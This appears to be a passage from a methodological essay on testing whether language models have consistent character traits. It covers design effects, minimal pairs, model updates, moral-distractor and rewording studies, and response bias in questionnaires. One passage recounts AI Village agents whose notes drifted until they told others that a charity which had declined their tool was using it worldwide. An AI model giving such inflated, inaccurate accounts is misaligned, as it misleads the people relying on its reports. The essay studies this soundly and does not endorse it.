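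Other studies give very different proportions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score on a large multiple-choice test to differences between questions and under 3% to wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes about 11% of the variation in the originality of a model's ideas to reruns, and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. In the deception test in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), stronger models gave nearly the same answer to every rewording of a question, while weaker models' answers were closer to an even split. There is no standard figure, so a tester has to measure the variation for the model and behaviour she cares about.

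What the accounts example can show depends on how much wording affects the result. Suppose that harmless rewordings of either prompt shift the probability of a confession with a standard deviation of six points. With one wording of each version, differences in wording alone would give the comparison a standard error of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points, so a gap of five points would be no evidence about deadlines. Running those two texts more times would not reduce this error, but using thirty independent wordings of each version would bring it down to about 1.5 points. The tester can reduce it further by writing 30 wordings of the whole scenario and making a minimal pair from each, so that any effect a wording has on both versions cancels out.

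Even a one-word change can alter more than the tester intended. Saying that the board meets in ten minutes suggests urgency, but also that the user is stressed and can't do much about the mistake now. If the model confesses less often, any of these might be the reason. The tester could add a pair in which the user is stressed and the board meets in ten weeks, or one in which ten minutes is plenty of time to correct the figure. A minimal pair shows which text made the difference, but finding out which feature of the situation mattered usually takes several pairs.

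Scoring also adds error. Someone has to decide whether "you may want to double-check line 14" counts as admitting a mistake, and with thousands of runs the judge is usually another language model. Messing examined a safety test in which three models judged 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for about 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the judge's prompt and variation between repeated judgments each accounted for less than 0.5%. Because a lenient judge is lenient on every run, the tester has to compare several judges and check a sample of their decisions against human ones.

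### What 10,000 runs are worth

The claim that a model is honest covers many situations, and a tester who samples 50 of them 200 times each does not have 10,000 independent observations of its honesty. Survey statisticians met this problem long before language models existed. Interviewing ten members of one household is cheaper than interviewing ten strangers, but it says less about the country because people who live together tend to resemble each other. The *design effect*, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, traces to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish, measures the loss:

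design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If the model has the same probability of honesty in every scenario, ρ is 0. If it is always honest in some scenarios and never in the others, ρ is 1, and rerunning a scenario adds no information. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

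With 200 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.6 = 120.4, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 10,000 / 120.4, or about 83, independent observations. The table shows the equivalent number for other ways of dividing the 10,000 runs, along with the standard error for a model that is honest 90% of the time on average.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent observations | Standard error (points) |
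|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.7 | 23 |
| 50 | 200 | 83 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 20 | 806 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 6,250 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.3 |

Nearly all the benefit of rerunning the 50 scenarios comes from the first ten runs of each. One run of each is equivalent to 50 independent observations, and ten runs of each are equivalent to 78. More runs cannot raise that number above 50 / 0.6, or about 83. A tester who ignored the clustering and treated 10,000 runs as independent would report a standard error of 0.3 points instead of the correct 3.3.

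A ρ of 0.6 is a plausible guess, and the best measurements of ρ come from computer programming. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. Their estimates of ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On about 80% of the problems, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that benefited most.

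These figures may not apply to tests of character. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which reduces the variation between runs, and results also vary little when a programming problem is clearly too hard or too easy. A scenario that pits honesty against kindness might split a model's runs 60 to 40, and a test full of such scenarios would have a lower ρ. A tester can check this with a small pilot, since Zhou and colleagues estimate that two or three runs per problem are enough. One run per scenario is not enough, because the tester can't tell whether the model's behavior varies between runs of the same scenario or only from one scenario to another.

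All this assumes that the tester wants to generalise to situations like the ones she wrote. If she cares only about those 50, perhaps because they are the requests that a company's assistant receives most often, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty. The standard error for the 90% figure is then about 0.2 points, and extra runs keep reducing it. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. A claim such as "this model is honest" also covers new situations, so the larger standard error is the relevant one.

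Writing more scenarios also helps less than it seems to if they come from a few templates. Qiu studied school mathematics problems that researchers had made by changing the names and numbers in a smaller set of originals. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. Two problems from the same template had a ρ of about 0.74. If stories about honesty behaved similarly, 1,000 scenarios made by changing the names and jobs in ten stories would give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The loss is not always so large, since Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project.

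Reruns are much more useful for minimal pairs. If a tester writes both versions of each of the 50 scenarios, she can subtract one rate from the other within each scenario before averaging. This removes most of the effect of some scenarios nearly always producing a confession and others rarely doing so, because that difference affects both versions. Suppose the average rates are 90% and 85%, ρ is 0.6 in each version, and the effect of the deadline varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of ten points. The standard error of the average effect is about 4.4 points with one run of each version, 1.7 with 20 and 1.4 with 200. If she had used 50 scenarios for the ten-week version and a different 50 for the ten-minute version, the standard error would still be about 5 points after 200 runs.

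Similarly, when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, rerunning typically produced more noise than the choice of questions did, so averaging over reruns helped a great deal. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. This is compatible with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who measured each model's level rather than the difference between two models. Although reruns add little to an estimate of a model's average honesty, they greatly improve an estimate of how much one detail changes it.

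### Who the subject is

Running one model 10,000 times still produces observations of only one subject. Those runs can't support a claim about language models in general, or about what a training method does to character, just as 10,000 observations of one man can't support a claim about people in general. Such claims need many separately trained models, and even 20 models might provide fewer than 20 independent observations, because developers use similar data and methods.

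But one subject is enough for the claim that a particular model is honest, because the claim is about that model alone. Rerunning the model gives many observations of the same individual, which the seminary experiment lacked because it observed each student only once.

This reply assumes that the tester knows which individual she is testing. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, refers to six ways of framing an AI "self": as the weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage of versions, a character, or a *scaffolded system* (a model together with the software and tools around it). The choice affects the results, because the same weights can behave very differently under different *system prompts*, the instructions that companies usually give a model before the user's first message.

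*Stable Personas* (2026) assigned models personas that were supposed to show a characteristic weakly or strongly, then scored the conversations using the models' self-reports and observers' ratings. The assigned persona accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores, differences between conversations under identical conditions for about 7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. Scores were less stable when the models had no persona. The personas were designed to differ, so they were bound to account for a large share of the variation. Even so, a tester who changed the persona between runs would be measuring something close to a new subject each time.

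For most purposes, a tester can choose what to hold fixed based on the claim she is testing. If a company wants to know whether its customer-service assistant is honest, she should keep the weights and the company's system prompt the same and vary the customers and their problems. If someone claims that a model is honest whatever role it plays, she has to vary the system prompt as well. The number of different system prompts will then limit her precision, just as the number of scenarios does.

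Some philosophers think the individual is more short-lived than this suggests. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin defend a narrower view, that the individual is one model running in one conversation. The two views differ when a system switches from a standard model to a reasoning model partway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks the same individual continues, because the new model takes over the conversation so far, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new individual replaces the first.

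If either view is right, 10,000 reruns are 10,000 brief individuals, each observed once. The psychologists also observed each seminarian once, but the seminarians differed from one another before the experiment began, while the reruns are identical until the model draws its first word. Holland's assumption of unit homogeneity therefore holds for the reruns almost by definition. The probability *p*(*x*) describes each rerun at the start, and the comparison within a minimal pair is valid whether the tester thinks of one individual or many identical ones.

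If an individual exists only for as long as its conversation, a *lasting* disposition would be one that holds up from the first message to the last. Rerunning an opening question 10,000 times gives no evidence about whether a model's honesty lasts in this sense. The tester would need to rerun long conversations and compare the model's conduct early on with its conduct a hundred messages later.

### When the model changes

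When someone tests a commercial model over the internet, the company can replace the model's weights or change its hidden instructions without announcing it. Suppose the tester runs all the prompts with a ten-week deadline on Monday and all those with a ten-minute deadline on Tuesday, and the company updates the model on Monday night. Temporal stability has failed, and she will attribute the update's effects to the deadline.

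Running both versions in a random order throughout the test protects her from this mistake, because an update then affects both about equally. Her estimate of the model's overall honesty would still be an average of two different models, though. To avoid that, she needs a version that the company promises not to change, or a model whose weights she can download. She can also repeat a fixed set of prompts every day and look for sudden shifts in the answers. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of each problem in the same batch and still could not rule out drift, because they did not know when or in what order the companies had processed the requests. They present their results as measurements of the systems they had access to, and warn against treating them as permanent properties of a model family.

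Fixed weights do not guarantee identical output either. Servers handle many requests at once, and small differences in how they group and round the calculations can change one word, after which the rest of the reply may differ. Messing cites a study in which accuracy had a standard deviation of up to nine points for such reasons, even at temperature zero. A second tester should therefore expect to reproduce the probabilities, within their standard errors, but not the individual replies. Nine points is also larger than the gap in the accounts example, so both halves of a pair should run on the same equipment. If a company saves computing time by storing a reply and sending it again, the tester would count one run several times.

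Developers replace their models every few months, so a result about one version soon describes a model that few people use. Everyday claims such as "Claude is honest" are about a series of models, and each version is one observation of that series. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky discusses the AI Village, a project in which about ten models run continuously with their own computers and pursue shared goals. To her, successive Claude models seemed very alike, while OpenAI's seemed to change character markedly from one release to the next. These are one observer's impressions, but they suggest that results may carry over between versions better for some developers than for others.

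The Village also shows what happens when a model does remember. Its agents write notes to themselves and read them when they next start work. While trying to reduce global poverty, they emailed charities about a tool they had built to check whether people qualified for benefits. One charity reviewed it and politely declined. The agent that received the reply noted that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked them. In later emails, other agents said that the charity was using the tool, and eventually that it was being used worldwide. Each step was a small misreading of the previous note. Someone who saw only the last emails might well have concluded that the agents were liars, but Tekofsky thinks they had lost track of the facts.

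For such an agent, earlier trials do affect later ones, so causal transience fails much as it does for a person. But unlike a psychologist studying a person, a tester can save the agent's notes, run one half of a minimal pair, restore the notes and run the other half from the same point. Tekofsky's team does something related when it sets up side villages in which the same models start with no memories. If a model behaves differently there than in the main Village, the difference may come from its accumulated notes. Tekofsky suspects this of GPT-5.1, which seemed unusually concerned with ethics in the main Village.

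Restoring one set of notes 1,000 times measures the character an agent developed from one history. The same model might have developed a different one if an early email had gone differently. To claim anything about how the model generally turns out, the tester has to let several copies build up separate histories and then test each copy. Restarting ten copies 1,000 times each would produce 10,000 runs, but they would cover only ten histories.

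## How consistent models are across controlled variations

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent of the dime experiment for language models. Each model faced the same moral choices with and without a trivial event beforehand.

### Moral choices after an irrelevant story

Shaw and colleagues collected 60 "moral distractors" (30 short texts and 30 photographs) from sets that psychologists use to evoke emotions. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant text describes a slow Saturday breakfast, a neutral one describes someone brushing out a stiff hairdo after a party, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk man grabbing the reader's sleeve outside a train station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as the death of a relative, because these might reasonably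 excuse someone from their usual duties.

After each text came the word "Later" and a scenario from MoralChoice, an existing set of moral choices. In 687 of the scenarios one option is clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The other 680 are ambiguous, and both options break some moral rule. One asks whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers read off the probability of each answer, so they needed no reruns, and averaged over both orders of the options. For each of ten rules, such as "do not deceive", they took the scenarios in which one option follows the rule and the other violates it, and calculated

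*p*(follows) / (*p*(follows) + *p*(violates)).

The study tested four model families. Three of the four main models were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the fourth was OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1. The table shows how often each model followed the rule in the clear scenarios, as a percentage.

| Model | No text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
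| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

In the best-known result, Llama's score fell by a mean of over 30% after an unpleasant text. Neutral texts alone lowered it from 96% to 76%, so about 20 of the 30 points came from putting any story, even one about hair, before a very short scenario. Only about nine came from the story being unpleasant. Qwen's results show the effect of unpleasantness more clearly, because neutral texts did not lower its score and unpleasant ones lowered it by about 12 points.

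In the clear scenarios, GPT-4.1's rate of rule-breaking rose from 0.18% to 1.25% after an unpleasant text, a small but statistically significant increase. Qwen's rate rose by about the same proportion, sevenfold, from 2% to 14%. GPT-4.1 was therefore no steadier than Qwen in relative terms, though it was much steadier in the number of extra violations, with roughly 11 per thousand choices against Qwen's 119. In the ambiguous scenarios, GPT-4.1's results after an unpleasant text did not differ significantly from its results with no text.

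The researchers tested significance with a mixed-effects analysis, which gives each scenario its own baseline before comparing the conditions, and corrected for multiple comparisons. The analysis uses the pairing, but it treats only the scenarios, not the texts, as a sample from a larger set. Each category contained ten texts, so the very small p-values are strong evidence that these ten unpleasant texts lowered rule-following, but weaker evidence that unpleasant texts do so in general.

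Photographs had much less effect. Shaw and colleagues showed them only to Gemma and a version of Qwen that accepts images. Unpleasant photographs lowered rule-following by at most 1.1 points compared with no photograph.

The researchers also had the models judge other people. On 500 everyday questions of the form "Is this action wrong?", unpleasant texts raised Qwen's probability of answering "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%. The researchers report no significant effect on GPT-4.1, though the p-values in their appendix suggest a small one, and neutral texts made GPT-4.1 harsher than unpleasant ones did. Results were less consistent on 250 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Qwen sided with the writer against the other party 47% of the time with no text, 73% after a neutral text and 79% after an unpleasant one. This pattern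 would not be expected if unpleasant experiences simply made models harsher.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the effect shrank in clear scenarios but did not disappear. In one case, Qwen wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and reasoned about what a person in that state would likely do.

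### Stability between reruns and within a conversation

Models are most consistent when they judge the same case repeatedly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 each judge 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum three times. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96% of posts, and DeepSeek, the least stable of the four, did so on 87%. The temperature was fairly low, at 0.4, so these figures probably overstate the stability that users would see at higher settings.

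Personality questionnaires give similar results. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, which are models combined with software that lets them plan and carry out tasks. The scores of all six barely changed over five rounds under neutral conditions.

A model can be this stable between reruns and still drift within a single long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a trait can behave. A trait is *stationary* if the distribution of its scores stays the same from one stretch of the conversation to the next. It is *reflective* if its expected score in the next stretch equals its score so far. For example, if a model's truthfulness is reflective and it has answered 30% of questions truthfully, it can be expected to answer about 30% of the next ones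 truthfully.

To tell the two apart, Ward and colleagues wrote the first part of the conversation themselves, mixing good and bad answers presented as the model's own, and then recorded how the model answered new questions. GPT-4 gave harmful answers at about the same rate regardless of how many the conversation already contained, while davinci, an older OpenAI model, mirrored the earlier answers. For truthfulness, ten earlier exchanges barely changed GPT-4's average score, but its scores varied more when the earlier answers were false. After a longer run of false answers, GPT-4 began to mirror them, but the weaker models did not.

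Ward and colleagues suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern. If so, greater capability can make a trait less steady. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the results may not hold for current ones. Testers still need the distinction, because rerunning an opening question cannot show which kind of trait a model has.

### Rewordings and retellings

The 96% agreement between GPT-4.1's reruns was measured on identical text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite each post in 11 ways, and they counted how often the verdict differed from the majority verdict in the three original runs. Small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Sentences meant to sway the verdict, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", changed 10.8%. Retelling the story from another point of view changed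 24.3%.

They conclude that the effect of the small edits is largely within the noise of rerunning, because the three original runs disagreed on 8.3% of posts. But three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one new run is to differ from their majority. If each post has two plausible verdicts, a single rerun would differ from the majority a third to two-thirds as often, or on about 3% to 5.5% of posts. For DeepSeek, the small edits still look like noise. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 1.3% to 2.6%, well below the 7.3% of verdicts that the small edits changed, so even an edit as small as a remark about the weather probably does change some of its verdicts.

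The effect of point of view is too large to be noise. Third-person versions, where the writer is "the main person", changed 27% of verdicts. First-person versions changed 21%, though some did little more than remove the forum's jargon, turning "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Some of these changes may come from the instructions, since the paper also describes fitting them to each style of narration.

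When a model blamed only the other party, rewriting the post rarely changed its verdict (about 9% of the time), but when it blamed both parties or neither, the verdict changed about half the time. Of these changes, 58% altered whether the model blamed the writer at all. Rewriting changed a model's verdict most often on posts where the model also disagreed with itself between reruns. A tester can therefore rerun each scenario a few times to find the ones where wording is likely to matter.

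Changing the instructions but not the post also had large effects. Asking the models for an explanation first and a verdict second changed 23% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. When given the post without instructions, the models blamed the writer alone in 9% of replies, compared with 38% under the usual instructions.

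Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison does not establish their claim that instructions matter more than content. To test instructions, they chose posts so that the four main verdicts were equally common, so that sample contains many more borderline cases than the full set, in which more than half the verdicts blame the other party. The free-form replies add another uncertainty, because two people sorting them into the five verdicts agreed only 66% of the time.

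Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent on these posts, changing about 19% of their verdicts on the same sample. Reasoning helped somewhat in the clear scenarios that Shaw and colleagues used, so it may improve consistency mainly when the answer is obvious.

A change of wording can also reveal that an earlier test measured the wrong thing. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. An earlier study found that GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers, which favour saving the greater number. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) traced this result to the wording "Should I…?", which triggered safety refusals. These refusals had been misread as a moral position. When the question was "Is it morally permissible…?", 99% of GPT-4o's answers were utilitarian. The first question asks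 for advice on whether to kill someone, so a model can refuse to answer it and still judge the act permissible without contradicting itself.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *INCOHERENT BY DESIGN?*, tested whether three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters contradicted themselves when asked to reason within a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They asked three versions of a question about each scenario, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked each pair for conflicts. The share of pairs that conflicted ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The three versions stressed slightly different moral tensions, so some of the conflicts may be reasonable responses to different questions.

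### Consistency across situations

Rewording a post leaves its events unchanged, so it cannot test whether a model behaves consistently across situations. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a test called TRAIT that gives some evidence on this. They used GPT-4 to expand 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones, and then wrote five situations for each, making 8,000 questions. Each question offers four courses of action, two typical of someone high on the trait being tested and two typical of someone low on it.

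For agreeableness, eight models gave the same kind of answer in all five situations for only 12% of descriptions. The answers split four to one for 36% of descriptions and three to two for 52%. Choosing each answer independently at random, with a 65% chance of the agreeable one, would give almost exactly these proportions. So if you already knew how agreeable a model was in general, knowing what it did in one situation would be little help in predicting what it did in another that was supposed to express the same tendency.

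For narcissism, the models gave the same kind of answer in all five situations for 61% of descriptions. This higher agreement may mean only that the models rarely chose the narcissistic options. Random answers with a 10% chance of being narcissistic would match in all five situations 59% of the time. The TRAIT figures also pool several models and count sensible flexibility as inconsistency. For example, an agreeable person might accept a friend's choice of restaurant but refuse to lend him money a fourth time.

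Yu and colleagues told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just been through one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job. When told it had recently divorced, GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower on extraversion and 12 points higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 12 points lower on both conscientiousness and agreeableness.

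The direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size. The paper's table of average changes gives Claude a smaller response to divorce than to marriage, which is hard to reconcile with drops of more than 12 points. It is also unclear why a good model should keep the same score. If a questionnaire asks someone who has just lost their marriage whether they are cheerful, "less than usual" is a reasonable answer, and a model playing that person would be playing them badly if it answered as before. (Questionnaires also have measurement problems of their own.)

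The agent systems provide a more useful comparison because Yu and colleagues ran one of them, AutoGen, on GPT-4o-mini, which they also tested alone. In several of the places, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about two points, while AutoGen's fell by nearly 20. Under neutral conditions, AutoGen had been as steady as the models. A tester who measured only the model, or only the neutral condition, would have missed nearly all of this. The score of the other agent system, CAMEL, fell by about four to six points, so the difference between the two systems depends on the software around the model.

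*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios, far more than any of these tests used. Each scenario forces a choice between two values. Model families differed systematically in which values they put first, even when developers had trained them towards similar goals. These differences support comparative claims, such as that one model favours honesty over kindness more than another does. As with the Carleton students' total scores, they do not show that either model favours honesty in most kinds of situation.

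Developers run their own broad tests before release. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, describe automated behavioural audits in which one model plays the user in a wide range of conversations and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. The average score can show that a new model deceives less than the last one. The auditors would also need minimal pairs, which are conversations that differ in only one feature, to find out which features of a situation make the model deceive.

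### Broad traits or conditional ones

These results could mean that models have no broad traits. Shaw and colleagues lean towards this reading when they say their findings support a situationist picture of models. The results could also mean that models have narrower dispositions, like the "if … then" profiles of the children at the summer camp.

GPT-4.1's three reruns matched on 96% of posts, while changing the point of view altered 17% of its verdicts. Something in the retelling is therefore responsible for the larger change, since a model with no disposition at all on these quarrels should vary about as much between reruns as between retellings. The response counts as a conditional trait only if it is also predictable, meaning that the same condition pushes conduct the same way in scenarios the tester has not used yet.

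A tester could state some of these effects as rules and check them on new scenarios. Unpleasant texts lowered rule-following compared with neutral ones in all four main models that Shaw and colleagues tested, in both clear and ambiguous scenarios. Retelling a quarrel from another point of view tended to move verdicts from blaming one party towards blaming both or neither.

The small edits fail the test because they moved verdicts in both directions without any overall pattern. Knowing that a remark about the weather changed one verdict would not help anyone predict the next. GPT-4.1 may well respond the same way every time it is given that exact paragraph, but a disposition limited to one paragraph is narrower than even Doris's local traits, and calling it part of the model's character explains nothing.

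The case for a broad trait is strongest for GPT-4.1 in the clear scenarios. It chose the rule-following option at least 98.75% of the time on average, whatever kind of text came first. That easily meets Doris's standard and is hard to reconcile with the view that trivial details control everything models do. The same evidence counts against a broad trait in the small Llama model, because a story about brushing hair could change its conduct.

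However, the clear scenarios are barely diagnostic in Doris's sense. Choosing to help a hit-and-run victim requires no sacrifice when the model only has to print a letter, and hardly anyone would recommend driving on, so a score of 99.8% is weak evidence of a trait. The ambiguous scenarios are harder, but both options break a rule, so a lower score does not clearly indicate worse conduct. A better test of honesty would use situations in which the honest act is plainly right but requires a sacrifice, such as admitting a mistake when doing so will make the user abandon the task.

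The evidence suggests that GPT-4.1 tends to choose the right option across a fairly broad range of easy written cases, while in disputed cases its tendencies depend on the conditions. This evidence is somewhat dated, because GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025 and developers have since replaced them with more capable models.

### Which details ought to matter

Calling a change in a model's behaviour inconsistent assumes that the detail that caused it should have made no difference. This is easy to defend for some details, such as the order or labels of two answers. If swapping or relabelling the answers changes which one a model chooses, the model has made a mistake in at least one version. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes choices changing with the labels in self-driving-car dilemmas.

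In other cases, the model is right to change its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate edits that preserve the dilemma from those that add to it. One of their additions is that the other party has "done this kind of thing before". A repeated offence usually deserves more blame than a first one, so a model that ignored this detail would be making a mistake. Testers therefore also need pairs in which the verdict should change. Without them, a model that blamed the other party in every quarrel would get a perfect score.

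Many details are neither clearly relevant nor clearly irrelevant to the verdict. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. His certainty doesn't change what he did, but it might be evidence of how he treats her, and people often judge someone who shows no doubt more severely. Similarly, "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" could be useful testimony from people who know the couple, or just pressure to agree.

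The researchers themselves decided which details were irrelevant, and they acknowledge that this is difficult. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts and found that all kept the core conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a new point of view can subtly change who seems responsible and what they seem to have intended. Shaw and colleagues call moral irrelevance highly subjective. They reviewed their 30 texts by hand, but combining these with 1,367 scenarios produces about 41,000 pairs, too many to review individually. For example, having a drunk stranger grab your sleeve is irrelevant to whether you should cheat at cards, but it may be a reason for caution if the scenario is about letting a stranger into your car.

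Whether a detail is relevant also depends on the model's task. The researchers told a story in the second person and then asked, "Which of the following would you do?" A bad morning should affect the answer if the model is predicting what the person in the story will do, but not if it is choosing the right act. Qwen's remark about the user's mood suggests that it was at least partly making a prediction. The same shift in the answers could therefore be a moral failure or a sensible forecast. Asking "Which act is right?" and "Which act is this person likely to choose?" separately would help to distinguish the two.

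A tester can sometimes use a developer's specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to decide whether a change in a model's conduct is a fault. The specification could state, for example, that a user's mood may affect a model's tone but not whether it tells the truth. But specifications leave many cases open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found principles that contradicted each other and passages too vague to settle which response was better. In the scenarios on which the twelve models disagreed most, responses violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in other scenarios. Where a specification contradicts itself, a tester can't use it to identify faults. A specification also reflects what the developer wants, and the users of a counselling service might reasonably want their distress to affect the model's responses more than the specification allows.

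Testers can decide whether a detail should change the model's answer before they see the results. Several people who do not know how the model behaved could judge this for each pair of prompts, along with the direction of any change. Testers would then use the pairs on which the judges agree to test the model, and could report the disputed pairs separately. They could also ask the model, in a fresh run, whether the detail should matter. If it reliably answers that the weather is irrelevant to blame, but the weather still changes its verdicts, then it is inconsistent by its own stated standard.

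## Telling a trait from a response habit

A model that answered "4" to every question on a five-point scale would be perfectly consistent between reruns, but its answers would be no evidence of its character because they wouldn't depend on the content of the questions. A tester who uses repeated trials to support a claim about a trait therefore has to distinguish traits from habits like this one.

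### Random and systematic error

Averaging reduces random error, which changes from one observation to the next, but not systematic error, which shifts every observation in the same direction. If a test overstates a model's honesty by ten points, the average of a thousand runs will still be ten points too high, and its narrow confidence interval will make it look reliable.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows that a model's answers can be consistent but inaccurate. Six models played patients whose scores on a standard symptom questionnaire were already published. Over 50 independent runs, the scores of five of the models typically varied by only 2 to 4%, and in 30% of cases a model gave the same answer to a question all 50 times. But the scores were consistently higher than the published ones, so the models were portraying the patients as sicker than they were.

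Repeatability alone is weak evidence of a trait. Yu and colleagues concluded that models have a "stable and reproducible native personality baseline" because five rounds of a questionnaire gave nearly identical results. A model that answers "4" to every question would pass the same check. Lin suggests that some personality testing of models may be "prompt archaeology", in which repeated questioning uncovers whichever features of the prompt reliably trigger the same response.

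### Forward and reversed questions

Response bias is a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one option label, regardless of the question. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Psychologists guard against it by mixing forward questions, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reversed questions, where agreement indicates less. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward question and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one.

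Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express the idea as an equation:

response = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise.

The keying is +1 for a forward question and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of question in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

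On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, a model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 gives forward answers that average 3 + (3 − 3) + 1 = 4 and reversed answers that average 3 − (3 − 3) + 1 = 4. A test with only forward questions would give the model a score of 4, which looks like a fairly high level of the trait. If the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of one point, 10,000 answers would put the score at 4.00 with a standard error of 0.01.

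The tester scores a balanced test by flipping the answers to the reversed questions, so that 4 becomes 2, and then averaging 4 and 2 to get the correct 3. The table compares this model with two others that would score the same on a forward-only test.

| Trait | Bias | Average forward answer | Average reversed answer | Forward-only score | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
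| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |

The tester can also estimate the bias by averaging the unflipped forward and reversed answers, then subtracting the midpoint. For the first model, this gives (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1.

A balanced score of 3 could still come from either a model with a moderate level of the trait or one that answers "4" to every question. The tester can tell them apart by adding questions of different strengths. A moderately anxious model should agree that it sometimes worries and disagree that it worries all day, while a model that always answers "4" would give that answer to both.

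### How 56 models answered

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-question personality inventory that 20,993 people had already taken, asking each question in a fresh conversation. They also used 24 measures of willingness to take risks, for which they had data on 1,507 people. They counted each of the five personality traits as a separate instrument, for a total of 29. Some instruments were self-descriptions, and others were tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

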